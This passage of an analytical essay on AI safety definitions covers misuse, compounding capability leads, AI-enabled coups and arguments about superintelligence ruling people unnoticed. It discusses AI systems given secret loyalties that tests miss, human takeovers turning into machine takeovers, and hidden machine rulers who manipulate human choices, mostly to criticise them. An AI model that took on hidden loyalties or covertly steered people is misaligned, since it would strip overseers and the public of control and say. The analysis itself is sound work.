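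Biology may be more like the missiles than the software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable model might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a single study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. Defenders also need laboratories, factories and trials before they can give anyone a cure. But better masks and air filters could protect people from many airborne germs, even without a cure or advance knowledge of the germ.

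Harmful uses do not always outweigh helpful ones, but they may in some fields, or for a few years in almost any field. That could be enough for a catastrophe, because a superintelligence would be useful in nearly every field and an attacker can choose the one with the worst defences. Nielsen observes that people could improve their protection in many areas and still be in serious trouble if a single one proved too hard to defend.

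### Which definitions of safety this defeats

Any superintelligence that people can direct will be able to do serious harm on someone's behalf. How much harm it does depends on who can direct it and how well everyone else can protect themselves. Such a system can't be safe in the sense that nobody could get it to do anything harmful. Developers also can't remove every harmful use and keep a system that is good at nearly everything, which is another reason to reject "no harm from AI of any kind" as a target.

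A system can be aligned with its operator's intentions and still be unsafe for everyone else. A repair system that does exactly what the minister wants is as dangerous as the minister. Corrigibility has the same weakness, because an overseer who can correct a system's mistakes can usually also override its objection to spying. The White House accord's "behaves as intended" has this weakness too, unless someone restricts which intentions count.

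Carlsmith's definition is unaffected because he deliberately excludes human misuse. Definitions that cover only accidents in stated conditions are also unaffected. Such definitions could be useful targets, provided nobody presents them as protection against misuse.

Yudkowsky's omnipotence test holds up better. A system that would refuse to cause a catastrophe even with unlimited power would also refuse a bad minister's request to cause one. But the system in the test knows every fact, so it would have known that the spies who posed as a security firm in 2025 were lying. A real system with the same good motives could still believe them. A thief might also retrain a stolen copy to remove those motives, and the copy would then fail the test that the original had passed.

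A system can still meet a standard of "no unacceptable risk" that covers misuse, but examining the system alone can't show that it does. Nielsen compares this to fire safety, which requires changes to buildings as well as better matches. The ten-year standard suggested earlier for the repair system covered misuse by officials and copying by thieves. To show that the system meets it, the developer would need to know how quickly hospitals install repairs, how many clinics have nobody to install them, and who can open the ministry's list.

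## Checking whether one party's advantage would keep growing

Even a developer who could answer all of these questions today might have to answer them again next year, because the balance of power around the system can change. A minister who can read a rival country's secrets this year might be able to shut down its power stations next year and ignore his own country's courts the year after. How likely this is depends partly on whether an advantage in AI tends to grow or shrink.

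The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thought a small lead could become decisive if AI improved fast enough. If a project went from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few days or weeks, its nearest rival would probably still be near human level when the project finished. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

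### How a lead could pay for a bigger one

A government with a better repair system could use it to get further ahead in at least four ways:

- *Research.* It asks the system to improve its own code, and the improved version is better at finding the next improvement.
- *Money.* Other countries pay for repairs, and the government spends the income on more computer chips.
- *Military power.* It knows the flaws in a rival's networks and uses them to sabotage the rival's own AI project.
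- *Political power.* The ministers who control the system write the rules about who else may own one.

These channels work at very different speeds. A program can test a new version of itself overnight, but a chip factory takes years to build. A lead in one channel also doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. A company with the best model may still have no army to resist the police if a government feels threatened by it.

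More capable models don't always bring a laboratory more money either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that investors pay for most of what AI laboratories spend. For now, a laboratory's budget depends less on what its models earn than on what investors expect them to earn.

### When a lead grows

A simple model shows when a lead grows. Let A be a party's capability, and suppose it improves at the rate dA/dt = A^k. The number k determines how much faster a more capable party improves. If k is 1, a party with twice the capability improves twice as fast. If k is 0.5, it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because the easy discoveries are gone. If k is 2, it improves four times as fast.

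Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(k − 1). This rate rises with A only if k is greater than 1, so the leader grows faster than the follower in percentage terms only in that case. In the table, the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1.

| k | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 41.1 | 36 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 10 | 44,053 | 22,026 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |

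When k is 2, the leader's capability is 2/(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at time 0.5. Real capability can't become infinite, so the model must stop applying before then, but the leader could be far ahead by that point. When k is 0.5, the ratio of the two parties' capabilities falls towards 1, even though the difference grows from 1 to about 5. Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on the contest. For example, five extra soldiers give an army of 41 little advantage over an army of 36, but five spare interceptors may save a ship.

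In each of the three cases, the follower reaches every level a fixed time after the leader: 0.83 units if k is 0.5, 0.69 units if k is 1, and 0.5 units if k is 2. So we can't tell whether the lead is growing just from hearing that a rival is "only four months behind." We also need to know how much the leader gains in four months.

If capability doubles every d months, a developer with a lead of m months is 2^(m/d) times as capable as its rival. With a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, that ratio is 2. If the lead stays at four months, the ratio rises to 4 when the doubling time falls to two months, and to 16 when it falls to one month.

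AISI has measured a doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete. At that rate, the lag of roughly a month between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 corresponds to a factor of about 1.16 in task length, and a four-month lag would correspond to a factor of about 1.8.

But the length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't measure power, which also depends on things like soldiers, factories and votes. Suppose one model can complete ten-hour tasks and another can complete twenty-hour tasks. If taking over a hospital's network takes fifteen hours, only the second model can do it, so its advantage is much larger than a factor of 2. If it takes five hours, both models can do it, and the difference may hardly matter.

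### What copying changes

The model so far leaves out copying. Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff, study its products and sometimes steal its files. Suppose copying closes the gap at rate c, so a follower at B improves at the rate B^k + c(A − B).

If k is 1 and c is 0.5, the leader's advantage falls from 2 to about 1.2 by time 2 and keeps falling. If k is 2, the follower gains on the leader only while the follower's capability, B, is less than c. Once B passes c, the leader pulls away again, because the copying rate stays fixed while the leader's research keeps speeding up. Copying at a fixed rate can therefore delay a runaway leader but can't stop one unless k falls. Followers might get better at copying as their AI improves, but the leader could use its own AI to guard its secrets.

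Copying can speed up the whole field as well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several developers who learn from one another. A discovery at one laboratory improves the tools at a second, whose work then helps the first. This can make the group's progress self-reinforcing even if no member's progress would be self-reinforcing alone.

Burtsev compares three closed laboratories with three that share a lot. The gaps between the closed ones widen, and they take about six years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. The ones that share take under three years, even though he gives them 20% less research effort. He chose these numbers for illustration, so they aren't forecasts. Still, a government that shared its repair system to reassure its rivals might leave everyone less time to prepare for superintelligence.

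### Whether AI research is already feeding on itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate something very close to k for AI research. They ask when there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips. The condition is that the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- how strongly algorithms improve in response to research effort;
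- how strongly research effort increases in response to better AI;
- how strongly AI improves in response to better algorithms.

They put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The second number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

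The second number is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%, which is below the threshold. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

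Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, mentions in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it has also found people's answers to such questions to be badly calibrated. If the true figure were 2, each point would be worth only about 4%.

The threshold is just as uncertain, though. One of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list is that algorithms improve tenfold each year rather than threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be above it. If research effort is growing faster than they assume, the threshold rises instead. Faster growth is quite possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

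The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what to measure than which side of the threshold we are on. Two of the researchers who made it call it "very loose" in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They and their co-authors also expect the productivity gain from each point to increase.

### What laboratories report about their own work

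The most direct evidence comes from AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude leads or does large parts under close direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works entirely alone.

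This is a very fast change, but the index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The real gain may be larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller because supervising it takes time.

Anthropic has already run into this problem. As Claude writes more code, human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The repair system has the same problem when it finds flaws faster than hospitals can install repairs. A laboratory could remove the constraint by letting AI review the code too, but it would know less about what its systems were doing.

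OpenAI's figures are similar in kind. A chart that Willison reproduces shows the median researcher there spending almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and around $600 a day by late August. Researchers presumably wouldn't spend that much on useless tools, but the chart doesn't measure how much the tools help, and some of the increase may come from a more expensive model.

AI systems have done well on some tests of research skill and poorly on others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems given the code and data could reproduce the results of about a fifth of the papers in one test, and that fifteen months later they could do so for nearly all of them. Reproducing a result is easier than finding one. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. The models contributed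 little, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates that the volunteers needed about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% improvement.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly gathers the low-hanging ones, and after that you can't tell from the number it has picked whether it can reach the top of the tree. On this account, k might look high for a few months after each new model and then fall.

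### Acceleration that doesn't last

Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why progress might speed up and then stall. Suppose training a model takes two steps of an hour each, and AI makes the second step a hundred times faster. The total falls from two hours to just over one, and no further improvement to the second step can save more than another minute. AI might also run short of data, or of chips for the experiments that show which ideas work.

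Or it might get much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and only slightly better at everything else. A government in that position could have excellent software but little advantage in diplomacy.

Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and a lead grows if the result, R, is greater than 1. If R is 2 and a laboratory needs six months to turn a discovery into a better model, a small lead can at most double every six months, however many chips the laboratory buys. As easy discoveries run out, R falls below 1 again, unless someone finds a new approach that makes more of them possible.

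These limits make an endless acceleration unlikely, but they give less protection against a decisive advantage. A leader only needs to be far enough ahead, for long enough, to disarm its rivals or take over their laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues warn that fairly small differences in technical skill between firms and countries could lead to large differences in power.

### How far apart developers are now

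If k were already well above 1, we might expect the gaps between the leading developers to be widening, but their public models are very close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from March 2026, based on people's votes on which of two answers is better. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and xAI and Google were less than ten points behind. OpenAI had 1,481 and DeepSeek had 1,424. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer an answer from Anthropic's model to one from OpenAI's about 53% of the time, and to one from DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

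However, the gap between closed models and those that anyone can download grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. The gap is still small, and two dates are too few to establish a trend.

The ratings are also poor evidence about power. A voter who asks for a recipe won't notice that one model is much better at breaking into networks. The ratings cover only models that the public can try, so they leave out restricted ones such as Mythos Preview. A laboratory that used its best model mainly to build the next one could get far ahead without any change in the ratings.

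### From a technical lead to political control

Seizing power in one country might take a much smaller lead than overpowering the whole world. A minister who wants to rule his own country has to overcome its courts, army and voters. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger. People who seize power have always needed others to help them, and many attempts fail because soldiers or officials refuse, but AI could do their jobs instead.

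"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three main risks. An institution may replace its staff with AI systems that openly obey one leader. Someone may give systems a secret loyalty that tests don't reveal. Or a small group may have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities, such as planning and hacking.

The minister in charge of the repair system could use all three. He could reserve the newest version for himself and a few advisers, citing national security. He could offer the army and the election office free repairs, installed by a system he also controls. He could replace the engineers who might object with more copies of the system. Hospitals would be better protected than ever during this time, but when he lost an election, he could read his opponents' messages and switch off the networks they need to organise.

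A lead makes each of these steps easier. If the opposition, the courts or an allied country had a comparable system, they could search the repairs for hidden instructions. So the most useful precautions are probably giving several institutions access to the best systems, having outsiders look for secret loyalties, and training systems to refuse to help with a coup. Training systems to refuse protects people only if the minister can't get them retrained.

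The minister would also be taking a risk. According to a comment on the paper, someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to do so, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the system's aims differ from the minister's, he will have removed everyone who could have stopped it. A human takeover could therefore become a machine takeover, so people who worry about one have reason to worry about the other.

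### Limits on chips and electricity

A leader still needs chips, electricity and buildings. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. If there is just enough at the start for human-level AI, reaching 100 times that amount would take about 18 years. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips is now growing 3.3-fold each year, and at that rate it would take less than four years. Better algorithms could shorten that time further.

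Local opposition can also slow data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects collapsed because of it in the first three months of 2026.

Physical limits help followers most if those limits stop the leader first and followers can still buy what they need. If the leader controls the chip supply, scarcity protects its lead instead.

### Coalitions against the leader

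Weaker parties can also join forces. Suppose three followers start at 1 each and a leader starts at 2. The followers have 3 combined, so at first they can outmatch the leader together. If k is 2 and each works alone, the leader equals all three combined at time 0.25, when it has reached 4 and each of them about 1.33. An alliance formed after that would be too weak to outmatch the leader.

If they pool their research from the start and make progress as a single party at 3, they reach 12 by the same time. So when leads grow, a coalition has to form early, and a promise to help one another in an emergency isn't enough. Real laboratories would gain less from combining than this example suggests, since they would duplicate work and keep secrets from one another. A successful coalition may also become the new dominant party, and the rest of the world would then have the same worry about it.

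Slowing the leader down is another possibility, but a laboratory that paused alone would mainly change who leads.

### Barak's argument from relative power

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity could survive a superintelligence with bad aims. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea is poor and isolated today because other countries are stronger. Barak concludes that the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

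He imagines dividing the world's computing power among attackers, defenders and people who just want to make money. Better AI makes each unit of computing power more useful to attackers and defenders alike. If defenders have much more computing power, as police and armies now have more resources than criminals and terrorists, they should be able to keep the peace. They would also tend to discover new dangers first and have time to prepare.

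Barak accepts that AI might help attackers more than defenders, which would change how large a majority the defenders need. He doubts this change would be unlimited, partly because very large attacks are disproportionately hard. For example, killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, is less confident that defences will keep up, because institutions adapt slowly. If AI finds new threats ten or a hundred times faster, defenders might have most of the world's computing power and still not install protections such as air filters in time. A reader of Barak's essay makes the related point that the number of people one malicious person can kill has tended to rise with technology. Having more computing power than the attacker doesn't help defenders much if the attacker's weapon has to work only once.

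Barak does think we would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, so his argument depends on whether leads grow. If k is below 1, several parties will probably end up with comparable systems, and his balance could last. If k is above 1, one party could gain a permanent advantage.

Either side could gain the growing advantage. If the defenders start ahead and k is above 1, they pull away from the attackers, and a rogue system that starts late may never matter. A growing lead makes the world safer from everyone except the leader, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much we trust the leader. Barak himself doesn't count surveillance and authoritarian government among the problems that technical safety can solve alone.

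### Definitions that a growing lead would defeat

Suppose one government does get a decisive advantage, and its system is still corrigible and aligned with the minister. His rivals, the courts and the voters can no longer limit what he does with the system, as they once did, and its corrigibility and alignment with him never limited that.

By Carlsmith's definition, nobody has lost control to rogue AIs either. Whether there has been a catastrophe depends on the disputed part of the definition of "catastrophe", the permanent loss of humanity's say over its future. The minister's being human seems a weak reason to think humanity still has a say, because almost everyone would have as little influence as if a machine had taken over. A government that wants "safe" to exclude this outcome has to say so explicitly, because most of the definitions don't exclude it.

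A standard of "no unacceptable risk" requires someone to decide which risks are acceptable, and after a takeover only the minister's decision would count. A promise of no unintended harm in stated conditions may stop applying before the takeover. If engineers tested the repair system in a country with independent courts and strong neighbours, their results are little evidence of how it would behave once those courts and neighbours could no longer resist.

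Yudkowsky's omnipotence test works best when one party's lead keeps growing, because it is already about what a system would do with unlimited power, and a growing lead only brings the real situation closer to that. A system that passed would refuse to help the minister take over, as long as its designers had counted his takeover as a catastrophe. He could still try to replace it with a system that had never taken the test.

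The ten-year standard for the repair system could be kept if it covered what the government does with its lead as well as theft and misuse by officials. The developer would then have to estimate how far ahead the government will be in the tenth year. The first few years give her some basis for that estimate if k is below 1, but may give her very little if k rises above 1 even for a few months.

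## Checking whether safety would need machines that rule unnoticed

If one party's lead keeps growing, courts and rivals may eventually be unable to stop it from doing whatever it wants. If nobody gets ahead, many people may be able to cause a disaster. Either way, someone with a low opinion of human nature might conclude that only a machine could restrain everyone. People would probably fight a machine that openly ruled them, so it might have to rule unnoticed.

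### The argument in six steps

Written out in full, the argument goes as follows:

1. Some people will exploit any useful capability they can get.
2. Their advantages grow.
3. Catastrophe follows unless something constrains human decisions everywhere.
4. Only a system as capable as the ones people are exploiting could do that.
5. Open rule by such a system would itself be a catastrophe, or people would resist it or capture it.
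6. So only unnoticed rule avoids catastrophe.

This is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed here defends all of it. The first two steps hold only in part, since harmful uses don't always outweigh helpful ones and leads grow only under certain conditions. The third step comes from Nick Bostrom, who doesn't claim to know it is true. The philosopher Phil Torres defends something close to the fourth. The fifth combines a philosophical objection to being ruled, developed by Robert Sparrow, with the practical worry that a minister might take the ruling machine for himself.

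The conclusion appears mainly in stories and thought experiments. In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", computers called the Machines manage the world's economy. After small things go wrong, such as a canal falling behind schedule, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing the errors on purpose so that people who oppose them lose their positions. When a politician protests that humanity has lost its say in its future, she replies that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of the weather, wars and economic forces they didn't understand.

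*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. One is the "protector god", an AI with almost unlimited knowledge and power that makes people as happy as it can while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

A 2022 question on the forum LessWrong, *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, suggests that we may have little choice about being ruled unnoticed. Its writer, who admits to being confused, describes two ways life with a well-aligned superintelligence could go. In one, the system predicts and manipulates people so well that it settles the result of every choice in advance, and can at most preserve their experience of free will. In the other, people stay in charge by limiting the system's power or shielding their own decisions from it.

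Step 5 gives two reasons against open rule, but secrecy helps with only one of them. If open rule is a catastrophe because humanity permanently loses its say, then unnoticed rule is a catastrophe too, because people have just as little say. The argument would then show that nothing avoids catastrophe. Step 6 requires that open rule fail for a different reason, which is that people would fight the ruler, take control of it, or be miserable knowing about it.

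### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The case for step 3 is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, so they are relying on the urn containing no black balls.

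Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Szilard couldn't have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If a government had closed the physics departments, the students it threw out would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Sooner or later extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

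The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they sufficiently leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law;
- no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems;
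- people have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

A rough calculation shows why a few destructive people could matter so much. Suppose one person in 100 million would destroy a city in any given year if it were easy. With eight billion people, that makes 80 cities a year. If police stopped 99% of the attempts, almost one a year would still succeed. If they stopped 99.99%, the world would lose a city about once in 125 years. The world might be able to bear that, but if each attack could end civilisation, the chance of at least one success in a century would be about 55%.

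According to The Next Web (2019), Bostrom considers four remedies. People could restrict technological development, ensure that no large population has the usual range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. None of these remedies has to be secret. In his conclusion, reproduced in the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, he writes that protection against such dangers in general would require closing both the policing gap and the governance gap. He calls this a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, meaning one that other reasons might outweigh.

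### Whether every decision needs constraining

Even if Bostrom's hypothesis is true, it supports something weaker than step 3. He leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. According to a summary of his *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

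Controls on materials can sometimes replace controls on people. In the calculation above, keeping the materials from all but one person in 10,000 would reduce attacks as much as police who stopped 99.99% of them, provided that would-be attackers were no better than anyone else at getting the materials. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers wouldn't need their own machines. This approach wouldn't work for his imaginary bomb because it uses glass, which everyone has. Worldwide policing is necessary only if a black ball can be made from things that people can't do without.

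A government could also watch everyone without making all their decisions for them. The policing that Bostrom describes would stop actions that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose. A government that did this would know far too much about its citizens, but it could still let them choose their jobs, spouses and next government. The policing might not be permanent, either. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability closes once people can afford protection against it, although protection against some weapons may be impossible.

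Law and deterrence also prevent some disasters. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But deterrence doesn't stop people who are willing to die. It can also fail between governments if a new weapon gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first.

Several institutions with comparable AI systems might check one another. The LessWrong essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* objects that a strategic advantage can make formal checks and balances "practically irrelevant". That is true of a large advantage, so whether this remedy works depends on whether the leading institution's advantage keeps growing. The evidence on that is still poor.

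Torres (2019) argues in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that governments can't solve the problem by watching their citizens, because dual-use technologies give small groups unprecedented means of attack, which also weaken the states that would have to police them. Torres thinks the only plausible solution at present is a "supersingleton", a single world authority run by a friendly superintelligence.

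This supports step 4, but only if superintelligent systems are already widespread. If nobody has built one, ordinary inspectors might be able to find the very large data centres a first attempt would probably need. Torres also undermines step 5, because the supersingleton is to rest on a "post-singularity social contract", and people can hardly make a contract with a ruler they don't know exists.

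### Tegmark's other futures

According to step 6, only unnoticed rule by machines can avoid catastrophe, so a single alternative that also avoids it would refute the step. Conn's list has eleven futures besides the protector god. Four of them don't avoid catastrophe: humanity destroys itself, AI conquerors get rid of it, AI "descendants" replace it, or an AI zookeeper keeps a few people who lament their fate. The other seven are possible counterexamples.

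| Future | How it works | Main weakness as a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Property rights keep the peace between people, superintelligences and minds that run on computers | The strongest party has to respect everyone else's property |
| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and guarantee everyone an income | A contented population may still include a few people who want to destroy it |
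| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society, and most people approve | People may be unable to remove it |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes as little as it can | It doesn't prevent other kinds of disaster |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it invents | Everything depends on who those people are |
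| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans certain AI research for good | The rulers are tyrants |
| Reversion | People go back to living without modern technology, like the Amish | Someone has to stop the rest of the world from changing its mind |

The benevolent dictator is a counterexample to the practical half of step 5, because people who approve of their ruler have little reason to fight it. It may still be a catastrophe, because if nobody can dismiss the dictator, humanity has permanently lost its say, however popular the dictator is. People who don't approve would also have nowhere to go.

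The only decision the gatekeeper takes away from people is whether to build another superintelligence. Some constitutions already contain a few principles that no majority can change, and few people would say that those countries have lost control of their future. The sacrifice is greater here, though, because in Tegmark's version technological progress stops for good. A gatekeeper also would not stop a cult from growing a deadly virus. Its designers could have it prevent any attack that would kill millions, but it would then have to watch many more people.

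A gatekeeper that could be trusted with this job would be hard to build. But a protector god needs everything a gatekeeper needs, including enough power to stop anyone and aims that stay good, and it also has to hide. So developers who could build the protector god could presumably build the gatekeeper. This seems to me the most serious problem for step 6.

A defender of step 6 might reply that criminals would find ways around any ruler they knew about. Shops deal with this problem by hiring plain-clothes detectives. Shoppers know there are detectives and can take the shop to court, but they don't know who the detectives are. A gatekeeper could similarly keep some of its methods secret while everyone knew that it existed and what it was for.

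### Predicting a choice and arranging it

Predicting what people will do doesn't by itself take away their choices. The LessWrong question suggests otherwise, that any superintelligence would end up ruling people because it would know in advance what they were going to do. But a woman who knows that her husband will order the fish doesn't make him order it by knowing. She would make him order it if she told him that the kitchen was out of everything else.

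Yudkowsky gives a more precise example in his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*. An AI predicts that you will earn $999,750. Its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. If you had decided not to work, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to the result, even though you seem to have earned nearly all of the money yourself.

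The table compares this policy with two others.

| You earn | You end up with, if the AI always gives $250 | If it tops you up to $1,000,000 | If it always gives $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,250 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The AI that always gives a million helps you most, but it controls you less than the one that tops you up, because each dollar you earn still adds a dollar to your total. In the last row, the first two policies look the same, because in both the AI gives you $250 and you end up with a million. To tell them apart, you would have to know what the AI would have done if you had earned less.

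Even a fixed gift could be a form of control. If the AI gave you a million dollars because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, it would still have arranged the result. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes the AI's reasons matter as well as its actions. He thinks people may reasonably want not to be steered too closely, even if that makes a helper's job harder.

He therefore proposes that a superintelligence could improve the rules people live under and otherwise leave them alone. He compares this to courts that follow precedent. Their decisions may not be the best possible, but people can predict them and plan accordingly. Gravity also makes no exceptions for individuals, so engineers who design aeroplanes can learn how it works and use it. This also answers Susan Calvin, because the weather and the economy limit what people can do but don't watch for their plans and quietly cancel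 them.

A reply to *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* makes a similar proposal, using the word "slack". An AI with no slack would arrange for you to sip your water at 10:04:22 rather than 10:04:25 if that were even slightly better. An AI with slack would have no preference between some outcomes that depend on a human choice, or would set its preference aside, though it could still predict the choice.

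The person who asked the question doubts that this makes sense, because a superintelligence might get people to ask for anything without forcing them. The repair system, for example, has to send its warning to a hospital manager at some time and in some words, and it may be able to predict how she would react to every version, so it can't avoid influencing her. But it can follow a fixed rule, such as sending all warnings at nine in the morning in a standard format with the worst flaw first, regardless of the reaction it predicts. She may then ignore a warning that better-chosen words would have persuaded her to act on, and her hospital may suffer for it.

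Leaving every outcome open would go too far. Another reply describes an AI that carries out any order, even one that destroys the universe, after asking the user to confirm. Most people would want it to refuse to destroy the universe. So a sensible design might leave most outcomes open and openly rule out a short list of disasters, much like the extended gatekeeper.

### Sparrow's argument from domination

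Suppose that someone builds a hidden ruler anyway, and that it is kind. Whether this is "safe" depends partly on whether safety includes freedom. Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to avoid being dominated.
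3. Anyone who should want to avoid being dominated should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.
4. So we should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.

The second premise relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the person subject to it has no control over it. Pettit gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

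Sparrow's third premise holds because a superintelligence could interfere with anyone and nobody could stop it. Its kindness would be no more protection than the rider's good mood. Citizens can ultimately control a government by overthrowing it, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence.

Luck tests this premise by replacing the superintelligence with God. God's goodness wouldn't stop God from being able to interfere, and people couldn't overthrow God either. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look each other in the eye as equals, and nobody could do that with God. Sparrow's reasons therefore apply to God as well as to a superintelligence, so someone who accepts the argument should apparently also want God not to exist.

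Luck concludes that the third premise survives and questions the first instead. He imagines that people become decadent and decide to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxuries. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would have to let them, while one that could dominate them would step in. Luck thinks the future in which it steps in would be better. He therefore argues that we should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as we can be while something can still stop us for the right reasons, as parents can stop their children. He isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would use such power well.

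Luck's example is a persuasive reason to want something that can stop people from committing atrocities, but it doesn't show that this power should be beyond anyone's control. Courts and other countries can also stop a government, and they answer to somebody. Parents answer to courts too, and their children eventually grow up. The example doesn't require secrecy either, because a superintelligence that everyone knew about could stop the attack on the aliens just as well.

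Unnoticed rule is a particularly clear case of domination, since people can't contest interference they don't know about. It would also make the eyeball test misleading, because people could all look one another in the eye and conclude that they were free without knowing that another party ruled them.

Sparrow's argument counts against much more than hidden rulers, however. Domination depends on what a party could do, so any superintelligence that people couldn't stop would dominate them, even if it only proofread documents. The gatekeeper would dominate them too. Luck notes that Pettit allows for degrees of domination, so a gatekeeper with a narrow and public task might dominate people less than a protector god. But someone who wants "safe" to exclude domination altogether can accept only a superintelligence that people can actually correct and switch off.

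### Whether feeling free is enough

The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold describe the conflict as one between safety and autonomy. People treat one another badly, so a machine that merely shared human values might amplify the worst of those values. To be safe, they say, we should want machines that behave better than we do. But such machines might discourage us from behaving badly, perhaps so skilfully that we wouldn't notice the limits on us. They ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

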